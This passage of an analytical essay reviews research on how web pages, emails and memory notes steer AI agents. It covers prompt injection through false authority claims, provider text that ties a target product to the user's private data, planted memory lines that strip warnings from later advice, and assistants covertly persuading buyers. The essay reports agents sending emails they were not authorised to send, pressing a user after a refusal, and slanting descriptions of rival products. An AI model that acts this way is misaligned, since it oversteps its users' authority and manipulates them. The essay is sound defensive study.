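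This is only weak evidence about agents that read hostile pages. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, and the persuasion took place in conversation. A longer search is also not necessarily worse. But a rule against following instructions found in data could not have prevented the change, because the argument contained no instruction about the later task.

A harder problem arises when the data contain a claim about authority. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the department head really did approve it. If the agent disregards all such statements, it will refuse refunds that were properly approved, and if it believes them all, it will pay anyone who writes one. Sorting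 the email into instructions and data doesn't help, because the statement about approval is data that the agent needs.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose judging these cases by contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the context in which it occurs. For example, a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each norm: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition that authorises the flow, such as consent or a legal duty).

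Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosing information to acting on it. They treat an agent's action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. Applied to the chairs, the parameters look like this:

| Parameter | Question about the action | The order from B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee |
| Receiver | Who receives the result? | B |
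| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company's |
| Information type | What is the action or transfer? | A binding order for 200 chairs |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The employee's request and the manager's approval |

Many known attacks give the agent a false value for one of these parameters. For example, a message made to look as if it came from the user gives a false sender, and an invented company policy gives a false transmission principle. Attacks that look very different can therefore have the same effect, and a filter that matches the wording of past attacks may miss new ones.

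An agent that gets all five parameters right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests. In the purchase from B, the table contains no false entry, since the employee did ask for chairs and the manager did approve the order. The agent's mistake was to judge that B served the company best. Contextual integrity helps to locate that mistake, but the standard for a good purchase has to come from the company. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn against treating the framework as a solution and note that reasonable people disagree about norms.

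### The paired emails

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of realistic business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. One email has a claim that somebody has already authorised the recipient's AI assistant to reply, or that a policy allows it. The other has an ordinary request or a remark that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither contains wording typical of prompt injection.

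They first gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta trained to detect injections. They measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that a classifier scores a random email with an authority claim higher than a random neutral one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect the attacks they were built for. The classifiers were given only the email, but whether its claim was false depended on what the user had authorised. A careful person with only the email couldn't have known either. OpenAI had this difficulty in mind when it compared such detection to detecting a lie. The experiment does show that scanning incoming text can't be enough when the deciding fact isn't in the text.

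The next test therefore gave an assistant that could send emails both an email and the user's request. The request was either restrictive, authorising only reading, such as summarising the inbox, or permissive, authorising replies. The test compared LLaMA-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each assistant sent an email.

| Request and email | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B | Appropriate rate |
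|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% | 0% |
| Restrictive, authority claim | 54.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Permissive, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% | about 100% |
| Permissive, authority claim | 97.7% | 99.8% | about 100% |

SecAlign, the safety-trained model, overstepped the user's request more often than LLaMA, the ordinary one. The false claim of authority raised the rate by only 4.2 percentage points for LLaMA and 3.1 for SecAlign. Both models mostly failed to work out what the user had allowed, even when nobody was deceiving them. The assistant had standing instructions to send emails without asking when it judged this appropriate, which probably raised all the rates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have been trained for simpler situations, in which outside text should never lead to any action.

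A further test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public challenge and hidden in otherwise harmless emails. The user asked for a summary and for a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any emails, so both fully met the authorised-action standard. But LLaMA warned the user about 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign warned about only 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in data may also stop reporting them, even when the user has asked for such warnings. The test compared only one pair of models, and other training methods may avoid the problem. Anthropic's wording asks Claude to take the presence of such instructions into account, which is at least the right aim.

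The fixed emails led newer models to send unauthorised replies at very different rates, from 0.67% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. But an automated attacker that could revise its emails succeeded even against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that better training can't fully remove this weakness. They argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Their argument has four premises, which the travel refund illustrates:

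1. For some actions, there is a claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Paying the refund is appropriate if the department head approved it.
2. An attacker can make the same claim when it is false.
3. When the agent decides, it has no evidence that distinguishes the true claim from the false one.
4. What the agent does depends only on what it has observed.

The agent therefore either pays both the honest employee and the attacker or refuses both. The argument also applies to judgements of legitimacy. An email may truthfully warn that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today, but an attacker can write the same email when there is no such client.

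An appendix contains a formal version. Let w⁺ be a state of the world in which the action is appropriate and w⁻ one in which an attacker has produced the same appearance. The agent's observation O consists of everything it has verified and everything it has merely been told, and O(w⁺) = O(w⁻). A policy may be random, but it has to assign the action one probability p for that observation. The probability of carrying out the attack in w⁻ is then p, and the probability of blocking the appropriate action in w⁺ is 1 − p, so

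p + (1 − p) = 1

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of ½ or more. This resembles the coin-toss limit on an agent that ignores its documents. There the agent's answer could not depend on the difference between two states, and here the agent cannot see the difference.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. The bound of ½ applies to the worse of two states, not to the average over an agent's work. If one in a thousand refund requests that look alike is fraudulent, an agent that pays them all makes one mistake per thousand requests, and a company may accept that for small refunds. The calculation changes if attackers notice that false claims work and make more of them, or if a single payment is large enough to matter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also say they have not proved that every deployment has an indistinguishable pair.

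The third premise is the most doubtful. If an agent can ask the department head through a channel the email's author doesn't control, it will observe different answers in the two states, and the theorem will no longer apply to this pair, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Their experiments also suggest that many of today's errors come from cases that an agent could tell apart. In one experiment, the user delegated a certain kind of work, and someone then made a request outside it. Without any earlier exchanges, three models carried out the request in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases. After they had seen examples of legitimate requests, the rates fell to between 7.0% and 24.5%, while the models still carried out more than 90% of the requests they should have. If the two kinds of request had looked identical, no policy could have reduced one error so much without increasing the other.

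In a second experiment, the same email thread contained an authorised and an unauthorised request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised one 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34%, and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user had explicitly stated that they must approve messages to outsiders, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Neither experiment involved an attacker, who would have tried to make the cases look alike again.

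Independent verification thus changes "always" to "whenever the agent cannot check, or checking takes too much effort". How much this helps depends on the claim. Whether the user or a manager has approved something is usually easy to find out, because those people are within reach. Whether a supplier's chairs will last five years is much harder to check, and looking it up may only lead to another stranger's page. Knowing who wrote a text is not enough either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that authentication shows where data came from, not whether it is correct, so B's page would pass even if its claims were false. Some influence also doesn't depend on a false statement, so verification finds nothing wrong.

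### Four kinds of influence

B's page could affect the purchase in four ways that call for different responses. It could contain a command telling AI agents to rank B first. It could advertise a 20% discount on large orders when B does not intend to honour the discount. It could show a truthful comparison table that lists only the features on which B's chairs beat the others. Or it could advertise the same discount, and B would honour it.

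| Influence | Does obeying only the user remove it? | Does checking the facts help? | What a faithful reader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Yes, if the model keeps to the rule | There is no fact to check | Gives the order no weight |
| False claim | No | Yes, it exposes the claim | Rejects the claim if a check is possible |
| True but selective claim | No | No, every statement is true | Weighs price first and warranty second |
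| Relevant fact | No, and it shouldn't | Yes, it confirms the fact | Recommends B |

The proposal to treat everything else as data was designed to handle only the command. Even here, ignoring the text completely would be a mistake, because the manager would probably want to know that a supplier is hiding orders to its customers' software.

The false discount and the real one are an indistinguishable pair of the kind the theorem describes, because B's page reads the same in both cases. With the discount, 200 chairs from B cost €33,600 (€168 each), which is €2,400 less than A's price. An agent that distrusts every attractive offer would miss that saving. One that believes every offer would order from B and might then receive an invoice for the full €42,000, which is €6,000 more than A's price. The company can ask B for a binding quotation, which commits B to the price, so the company doesn't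 have to find out whether B is honest.

The selective table is different, since a quotation would confirm everything in it. What is wrong is the weight it gets. When the user has stated the criteria, there is an exact test for this. Let φ(d) stand for the true prices and warranties in the pages d. A faithful recommendation should depend on the pages only through these facts:

if φ(d) = φ(d′), then S(d) = S(d′)

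This is noninterference for everything on the pages except what the user asked about. If removing the table changes the winner while all prices and warranties stay the same, the table has improperly influenced the recommendation. The command fails the same test. The real discount passes because it affects the recommendation by changing a price, as the employee wanted.

The test is only as good as the criteria, though. Suppose the employee had asked for "the best chairs for our office" and said nothing about price or warranty. The agent would then have to decide what makes an office chair good, partly on the evidence of B's table. The table might mention adjustable lumbar support, which the employee had never thought about and would be glad to learn about. It might also lead the agent to treat a minor feature as decisive just because B offers it. Human buyers learn from sellers in the same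 way and run the same risk. Distinguishing these two effects requires knowing what the employee would accept as a good reason for choosing a chair, and none of the three pages contains that.

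## How outside content steers summaries and recommendations

The purchase from supplier B is invented, so it shows only that text on a web page could lead to a bad decision without any unauthorised action. Researchers have measured this kind of steering in experiments, and Microsoft has found companies attempting it.

### Attacks on reasoning, memory and the overseer

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, classifies hostile content by the part of an agent's work that it affects. The table lists five of the paper's six classes. The sixth, systemic traps, concerns many agents reacting to the same content.

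| Class | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Text that the agent reads but a person looking at the page doesn't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording that shifts a summary without giving any order |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a database that the agent consults later |
| Behavioural control | Action | A command to send private data to the attacker |
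| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A harmless-looking technical summary that a non-expert would approve |

Action gates mainly protect against behavioural control attacks. An attack on the agent's reasoning can succeed without the agent ever proposing a suspicious tool call. The classes of attack overlap, since hidden text can be used in any of the others.

Some evidence on reasoning involves no attacker. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which models judged the same story differently when researchers changed its supposed author's name. In another experiment, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries on the same budget after reading distressing personal stories. Neither text contained instructions about what to conclude. A supplier could presumably shift a comparison through wording alone, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

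Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in 280 web pages and changed between 15% and 29% of the summaries, depending on the model. Keuper (2025) found that instructions hidden in scientific manuscripts made models that help with peer review much more likely to recommend acceptance. Summaries and review recommendations are ordinary replies, so a check on tool calls would have let all of them through.

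Much less was known about the last class. Franklin and colleagues expect attackers to use agents to wear down human reviewers, or to exploit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But they call the area largely unexplored, and their main example is a single incident report, in which summarisation tools repeated ransomware commands to users as steps for fixing a problem. Most experiments on steering also test only the agent's output, not whether anybody acts on it.

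### A provider that knows only its own product

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the influence of outside content as far as the user's decision. It studies proactive agents, which use what they know about a person to make suggestions without being asked each time. The attacker is a provider that wants to sell a particular product and can only write text attached to that product, which the agent will read. The provider can't change the user's instructions, the facts listed about any product, the agent's tools and permissions, or the way the user makes the final choice.

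The provider also knows nothing about the user, so it normally couldn't make a personal sales pitch. But the agent may read the user's notes, preferences and history, because it needs them to give good advice. The provider can therefore write general instructions that work for any customer and let the agent fill in the personal details.

Wang and colleagues describe an ordinary proposal as a triple (c, r, s), where c is the candidate the agent recommends, r is the reason why it suits this user, and s is an offer of further help. The provider picks a target c\* in advance and tries to shape all three parts around it. The three dimensions of the attack correspond to the three parts:

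- Target control keeps the agent's attention on c\* while it compares the candidates.
- Private binding has the agent connect what it knows about the user to properties that c\* really has.
- Prospective support has the agent offer help with the next steps for c\*, such as a setup checklist.

In the chair purchase, the agent might read the company's past orders and find that the last furniture delivery came three weeks late. It could then tell the manager that B delivers from stock within days. This may be true, and the manager has good reason to care about it. B never learns of the late delivery. The information goes only to the manager, who is already allowed to read it, so a policy on confidential data wouldn't block the message.

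The steering text in the experiments falsely claimed authority over the agent and told it how to treat the product. Of the four kinds of influence that B's page could have, this was a command, and an agent that obeyed only its user would have ignored it. Wang and colleagues adapted known forms of injection and did not test any defences. Their results therefore show what happens when an agent accepts such text, but not how often a well-defended agent would accept it.

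### What the simulated users chose

Wang and colleagues wrote 36 families of tasks about consumer goods, travel, software and research, and organisational decisions. They used 12 for development and 24 for the test. Each of the 24 had two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, giving 144 task blocks per condition. A profile contained a goal, four requirements, some preferences and past experience, and one irrelevant detail. The user could choose among three candidates, one of which was the provider's target. At the easiest level the target was stronger than the other candidates, at the middle level each candidate had advantages, and at the hardest level the target was worse in both quality and cost. The target was always compatible with the user's core requirements.

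The tasks ran in three existing environments for proactive agents. In PARE, the assistant can look up the user's notes. In TGL, a separate component first decides whether the assistant should step in. In ProPerSim, the software retrieves information about the user from memory and gives it to the assistant. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models simulated the user in turn: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The assistant could make one proposal, and the simulated user then made one decision.

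The main measure was target authorisation, the share of all runs in which the user explicitly chose the provider's target. Runs without a recommendation or a decision counted as failures for the provider. The table compares a neutral condition with the full attack, averaged over the six simulated users.

| Environment | Target recommended, neutral | Target recommended, full attack | Target authorised, neutral | Target authorised, full attack |
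|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Target authorisation rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. In every run, the agent only wrote a proposal, and the user made the decision and had the right to make it.

Most of the increase in PARE came from something other than customers the provider took from its rivals. The next table shows what users chose when GPT-5 played both roles. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

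| Environment | Chose the target, neutral → full | Chose another candidate, neutral → full | Chose nothing, neutral → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 11.8% → 88.2% | 24.3% → 1.4% | 63.9% → 10.4% |
| TGL | 23.6% → 56.9% | 22.9% → 0.7% | 53.5% → 42.4% |
| ProPerSim | 27.1% → 55.6% | 25.7% → 13.2% | 47.2% → 31.2% |

In PARE, the attack raised target authorisation by 77 percentage points with GPT-5 as the assistant. About 23 of those points came from users who would otherwise have chosen other candidates, and more than 53 from users who would otherwise have chosen nothing. In the neutral runs, GPT-5 almost never connected the target to the user's notes, and users rejected most of its proposals. The provider's text made it write fuller, more personal proposals, so the attack also corrected a weakness of the assistant. Five other models used the notes much more often without any prompting. With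 them as the assistant, average target authorisation rose from 33.8% to 61.7%, which is still a large increase but much smaller than with GPT-5.

The runs with an inferior target are better evidence of harm. When GPT-5 was the assistant and the target was worse than its rivals, no simulated user chose the target in the neutral condition in any of the 18 combinations. Under the full attack, 50.0% to 89.6% of simulated users chose it in PARE, 12.5% to 58.3% in TGL, and 16.7% to 29.2% in ProPerSim, although the facts about the candidates were the same in both conditions. Like the order from B, these choices meet the authorised-action standard but fail the faithful-decision standard.

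One published pair of runs shows how this happened. A user needed an API gateway, a program that controls access to an online service, and had previously had trouble with one that forced changes on the service's clients. The attack aimed to promote Rivo, which met the requirements but took 154 engineer-hours, against 140 for its rival Talo, and had poorer diagnostics and documentation. In the neutral run, the assistant recommended Talo and marked Rivo "Not recommended." Under the attack, it recommended Rivo, pointed out that clients would not have to change anything, and offered to prepare the configuration for review. The user accepted. The published reasons were all about how Rivo met the user's needs, and none was a reason to choose it over Talo.

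### Personal reasons and offers of help

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without some of its dimensions. These are the rates of target authorisation with GPT-5 in both roles.

| Provider's text | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Target control | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Target control and private binding | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Target control and prospective support | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
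| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Private binding added the most in PARE and TGL. It added less in ProPerSim, where the assistant receives the user's information anyway. An offer of help without a personal reason did not benefit the provider, although the agent recommended the target in 97.9% of those runs in PARE. Combined with a personal reason, the offer did help, mostly when the target was inferior. In PARE, TGL and ProPerSim, with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the user, it added an average of 2.8 percentage points for superior targets and 17.7 for inferior ones.

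This order varies between models. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant in PARE, the offer of help raised authorisation from 58.3% to 75.0%, while private binding raised it only to 62.5%. The full attack still worked best in every environment for both alternative model pairs the researchers tested this way.

Simulated users sometimes overruled the agent. With target control alone in PARE, the agent recommended a candidate other than the target in only 2.1% of runs, but users chose another candidate in 25.7%. When the agent also gave personal reasons for the target, users chose another candidate in 4.9% of runs. The reasons seem to have led some users to accept the recommendation instead of comparing the candidates.

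A replay experiment tested whether longer or more detailed proposals could explain this. The researchers took 43 task blocks from PARE with comparable candidates and showed the saved proposals to GPT-5 as the user, without running the assistant again. GPT-5 accepted 55.8% of the proposals written under target control alone, which had about 446 words. Shortening them to 239 words cut acceptance to 18.6%, while expanding them to 970 words raised it only to 60.5%. Proposals with correct personal reasons had 338 words, and GPT-5 accepted 90.7% of them. The simulated users rejected every proposal whose configuration did not match the user's requirements, including a long one.

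These users checked whether the suggested product met their requirements and refused it when it did not. They accepted the target because it met them, even when another product on the list was better and cheaper. The manager who approved the order from B made the same kind of check. The experiments can't show whether steering would also work for a product that plainly fails the user's requirements, because Wang and colleagues excluded such targets from the main test.

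Wang and colleagues treat the authorisation rates as results about their benchmark, because the tasks and profiles were synthetic and language models may be easier or harder to persuade than people. Estimating the effect on real people requires experiments with human participants.

### Steering after the user objects

In the main test, a user could only accept or reject one proposal. In a second test in PARE, the agent and the user could each send up to five messages. Its 25 tasks involved requests that the user had reasons to decline, such as attending an event, taking on unpaid work, giving product feedback, endorsing something in public or joining a weekly group. The provider's text stayed the same, so the agent had to come up with any reply to the user's objections itself.

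With GPT-5 in both roles, the attack raised the share of conversations in which the assistant supported the provider's goal at least once from 32% to 92%. When a user hesitated or refused, the assistant's next message still supported the goal in 31.3% of cases, compared with 20.8% without the attack. Strict authorisation, where the user approves every part of what the provider wants, rose from 8% to 24%, but this was an increase from two tasks to six, too few to rule out chance.

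The table gives the results for all five pairs of models. Sustained influence means that at least two of the assistant's messages supported the goal, with a user reply between them.

| Assistant | Simulated user | Sustained influence, clean → attack | Strict authorisation, clean → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 28% → 44% | 8% → 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 24% → 92% | 8% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | 16% → 36% | 0% → 4% |
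| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% → 52% | 4% → 0% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 48% | 0% → 0% |

The attack changed the assistant's behaviour in every pair but changed final decisions much less reliably. In one task, a software company asked to publish a sentence from the user's private support message as a testimonial, and the user refused. Without the attack, the assistant drafted the refusal, but under attack it first asked the user to reconsider, arguing that a purely personal attribution would not count as an endorsement by the user's organisation. The user refused again, and the assistant accepted the decision.

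The final decision was the same in both conversations, so neither violated the faithful-decision standard. But the user had to argue against an assistant that was supposed to be helping, and a less determined person might have given in. The simulated users' profiles also gave them clear reasons to refuse, and someone without a firm view on office chairs would have fewer.

### Promotional notes in assistants' memory

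Companies are already trying to influence assistants in this way. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which companies try to plant promotional instructions in an assistant's memory, the store of facts and preferences that many assistants keep from one conversation to the next. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services.

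Typically, a website offers a button that promises an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in later conversations. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that their makers advertise for making AI systems cite a site more often.

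The company's request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A system that labels everything in the user's messages as trusted would label the request as trusted too, much as OpenClaw's software treated group chat messages as the user's own.

These findings are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not give a success rate or identify anyone who made a worse decision because of an attempt. It says that how well they worked varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported. In its hypothetical example of the harm, a chief financial officer clicks such a button on a blog post, asks the assistant weeks later to compare cloud providers, and signs a contract worth millions with the company that the assistant has remembered.

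### How memory delays the effect

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as a cycle that repeats with every session. Let M_t be the content of the memory after session t, τ_t the record of that session, and x_t the user's request at its start. With W for writing and R for retrieval,

M_t = W(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = R(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where c_t is the remembered material that the software adds to the request. If the agent reads a hostile page in session 3, the page is part of τ_3 and something from it may enter M_3. The software can retrieve that material in session 20, when the page itself is long gone from the model's input.

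The attack fails if the system doesn't save the text, doesn't retrieve it, or retrieves it without any effect on the agent. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks, inserting the hostile text only once in each sequence. All five were susceptible, though to very different degrees. The text also sometimes spread, because an agent that acts on a remembered instruction may save a record of what it did, and this new entry has the same influence. Deleting the original entry may then not stop the attack.

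In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) measured how a planted note affects later advice. The user asks an assistant to summarise a local news article that contains one line addressed to AI assistants. The assistant then writes notes about the user for its memory. In a later session, the user asks an unrelated everyday question, such as where to set up a generator out of the rain. Cahyono prepared 100 such questions, each with a list of critical points that a good answer must include. Two other models graded the answers, and a point counted as missing only if both judged it missing.

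Two of the five assistants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always saved the planted line as the user's own preference for very short answers that leave out warnings. The table shows how many of the later answers lacked at least one critical point.

| Assistant | After the ordinary article | After the article with the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 84% |
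| GLM-5.3 Flash | 11% | 34% |

At least 97% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. For a user with an attached garage, Gemini's answer about the generator shrank from 333 words to five. The longer answer began with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in the garage, while the five-word answer covered only where to put it. Nothing in the short answer is false, so checking it against sources would not reveal the omission. When the right choice depended on the user's priorities, as with two types of life insurance, DeepSeek picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of cases and Gemini in 80%. With neutral memory, none of the five models did so in more than 3% of cases.

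The planted line had no measurable effect on the later answers of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. This seems to be mainly because of what they save to memory. Haiku never stored the planted preference, and Luna never stored the part about warnings. When the memory already contained a preference for short, simple answers, both models left out critical points more often. Luna's rate rose from 4% to 12% and Haiku's from 4% to 14%, so a note that gets into memory some other way could still affect them. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) reports that planted bias can also shift recommendations, drafts and summaries of neutral emails, with effects that vary by model and task.

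A gate has two opportunities to catch such an attack, and neither is promising. The first is when the note is saved. The gate could treat saving as a consequential action and ask the user to approve it, but a preference for short answers looks harmless. The second comes weeks later, when the advice reaches the user as an ordinary reply. An integrity label would help only if the software stored it with the note and restored it on retrieval. Without the label, the assistant would treat a stranger's sentence as information about its user that it should follow.

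The delay also makes the cause harder to find. Suppose that in March the employee asks the purchasing agent to summarise B's guide to office furniture, and the agent saves a note that the company cares most about lumbar support. In June the employee asks for the best chairs for the office, without naming any criteria. All three suppliers' pages are now honest, and the agent recommends B. An auditor who repeated the June comparison many times, with and without any suspicious passage on the pages, would find no difference. The recommendation would change only if the auditor removed the note from March.

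## How far people follow steered advice, and whether they notice

The provider experiments used simulated users, so they can't show whether a real manager would approve the order from B. A few studies have tested steering on human participants. In an early one, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people discuss two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant that favoured one of them, then make a hypothetical purchase. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% did not notice any steering. The steering also worked on people who noticed it, though less strongly.

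People lose nothing by making a bad hypothetical choice, so Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two larger experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book they expected to receive (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*).

### A real choice of books

The participants were regular eBook readers in the United States. They could choose from 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

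One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. Salvi and colleagues preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance.

| Condition | Promotion of the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Top positions on each page of results | 22.4% |
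| Chat placement | First position among the assistant's suggestions, with the catalogue's own description | 26.8% |
| Persuasion | The assistant has instructions to win people over to the sponsored book and not to reveal this | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | As above, but with a warning in advance and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Concealed persuasion | The assistant has instructions to persuade too subtly for people to notice | 40.7% |

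The result for search placement could be due to chance. Chat placement did somewhat better than chance, but not significantly better than search placement. The rate with persuasion was nearly three times the rate for search placement. All five models were effective at persuasion, with rates from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and no difference between them was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

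The label and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. Labels may still help, because the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 15 points. The two studies took place about two weeks apart, so comparisons between them are slightly less reliable than comparisons within one. Even so, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book although the software had identified the books it was promoting.

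### Why placement did little and persuasion did much

In the chat placement condition, participants saw five books side by side with the catalogue's descriptions. The sponsored book came first, so its position was its only advantage. In the persuasion conditions, the assistant wrote the descriptions of all five books.

Salvi and colleagues classified the techniques in these descriptions. Under open persuasion, the assistant linked the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than it did the other books. It attached caveats to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about one of the others. Plausible praise that nobody could check against the catalogue was also common, but demonstrably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points.

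The caveats about rivals best predicted that a reader would choose the sponsored book, followed by the flat descriptions and then the personal links. This is a correlation, because the models chose their techniques to suit each conversation, and some readers may have both drawn more persuasion and been easier to persuade. Enthusiastic praise for the sponsored book did not predict that choice, but it was so common that the analysis could hardly have detected an association.

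The results from the concealed condition fit this explanation. When the models had to be subtle, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personal links shrank from 65 to 33. Participants chose sponsored books 20.5 points less often than under open persuasion, and the measured differences in wording statistically account for over 90% of that drop. The label hardly changed what the assistant wrote, which may explain why it had so little effect overall.

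In the chair example, B can praise its own chairs on its own page, but it can't edit A's page. But an agent that B has steered describes all three suppliers, so it can raise a doubt about A's delivery times or reduce A to a single dull line. The manager, who hasn't opened A's page, would not know what is missing.

### Few people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of these books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who reported no bias.

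| Condition | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

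Most people did not notice the bias. Among those who did under open persuasion, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the promotion was easy to identify once suspected. Under concealed persuasion, the share who noticed bias did not differ significantly from the share in the placement conditions, where much of the suspicion was probably guesswork.

The low figure for labelled persuasion is harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the assistant's arguments. Some may also have thought that a promotion announced in advance didn't count as bias.

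The last two columns show how much participants valued their choice. Each could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and made this decision once before and once after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between conditions. Learning about the sponsorship lowered it slightly in every chat condition, while the fall in the search condition could be chance. In the persuasion condition, 26 of 404 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched the other way. After collecting the data, the researchers discovered that logistical problems prevented them from delivering the books, so they paid out the retail price instead. This can't have affected anyone's decision, since the decisions had already been made.

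Salvi and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that the assistant created genuine conviction. About two thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got. They also had little reason to regret a sponsored book, because sponsored books were selected at random and were about as likely to suit them as any other. Their confidence that the book was a good fit hardly varied between conditions.

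The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can redirect choices, but not that the redirected choices were worse. Many of them may have been good under the faithful-decision standard. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the experiment can't reproduce the supplier case, where B was worse by the company's own criteria.

### From the operator's instruction to a stranger's text

A larger difference between the book experiment and the purchase from B is that the experiment's order to persuade came from the operator, which runs the assistant and writes its standing instructions. Those instructions also told the models that participants had consented to being deceived. B has no such authority over the purchasing agent and can only write on its own page. Wang and colleagues note the same difference between the provider in their study and the operator in the book experiment. But their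 users were simulated, so neither study combines a stranger's text with human decisions.

Applying the 61.2% to B's page requires three assumptions. The first is that people respond to the same words in the same way whatever caused the agent to write them. This seems safe, because participants in the persuasion condition didn't know about the operator's instruction, just as the manager doesn't know about the text on B's page. The second is that the agent argues as skilfully for a stranger as for its operator. The results with simulated users make this plausible, at least for an agent that has accepted the stranger's aim. The third is that the agent will accept that aim, which is doubtful because developers train models not to, though with varying success.

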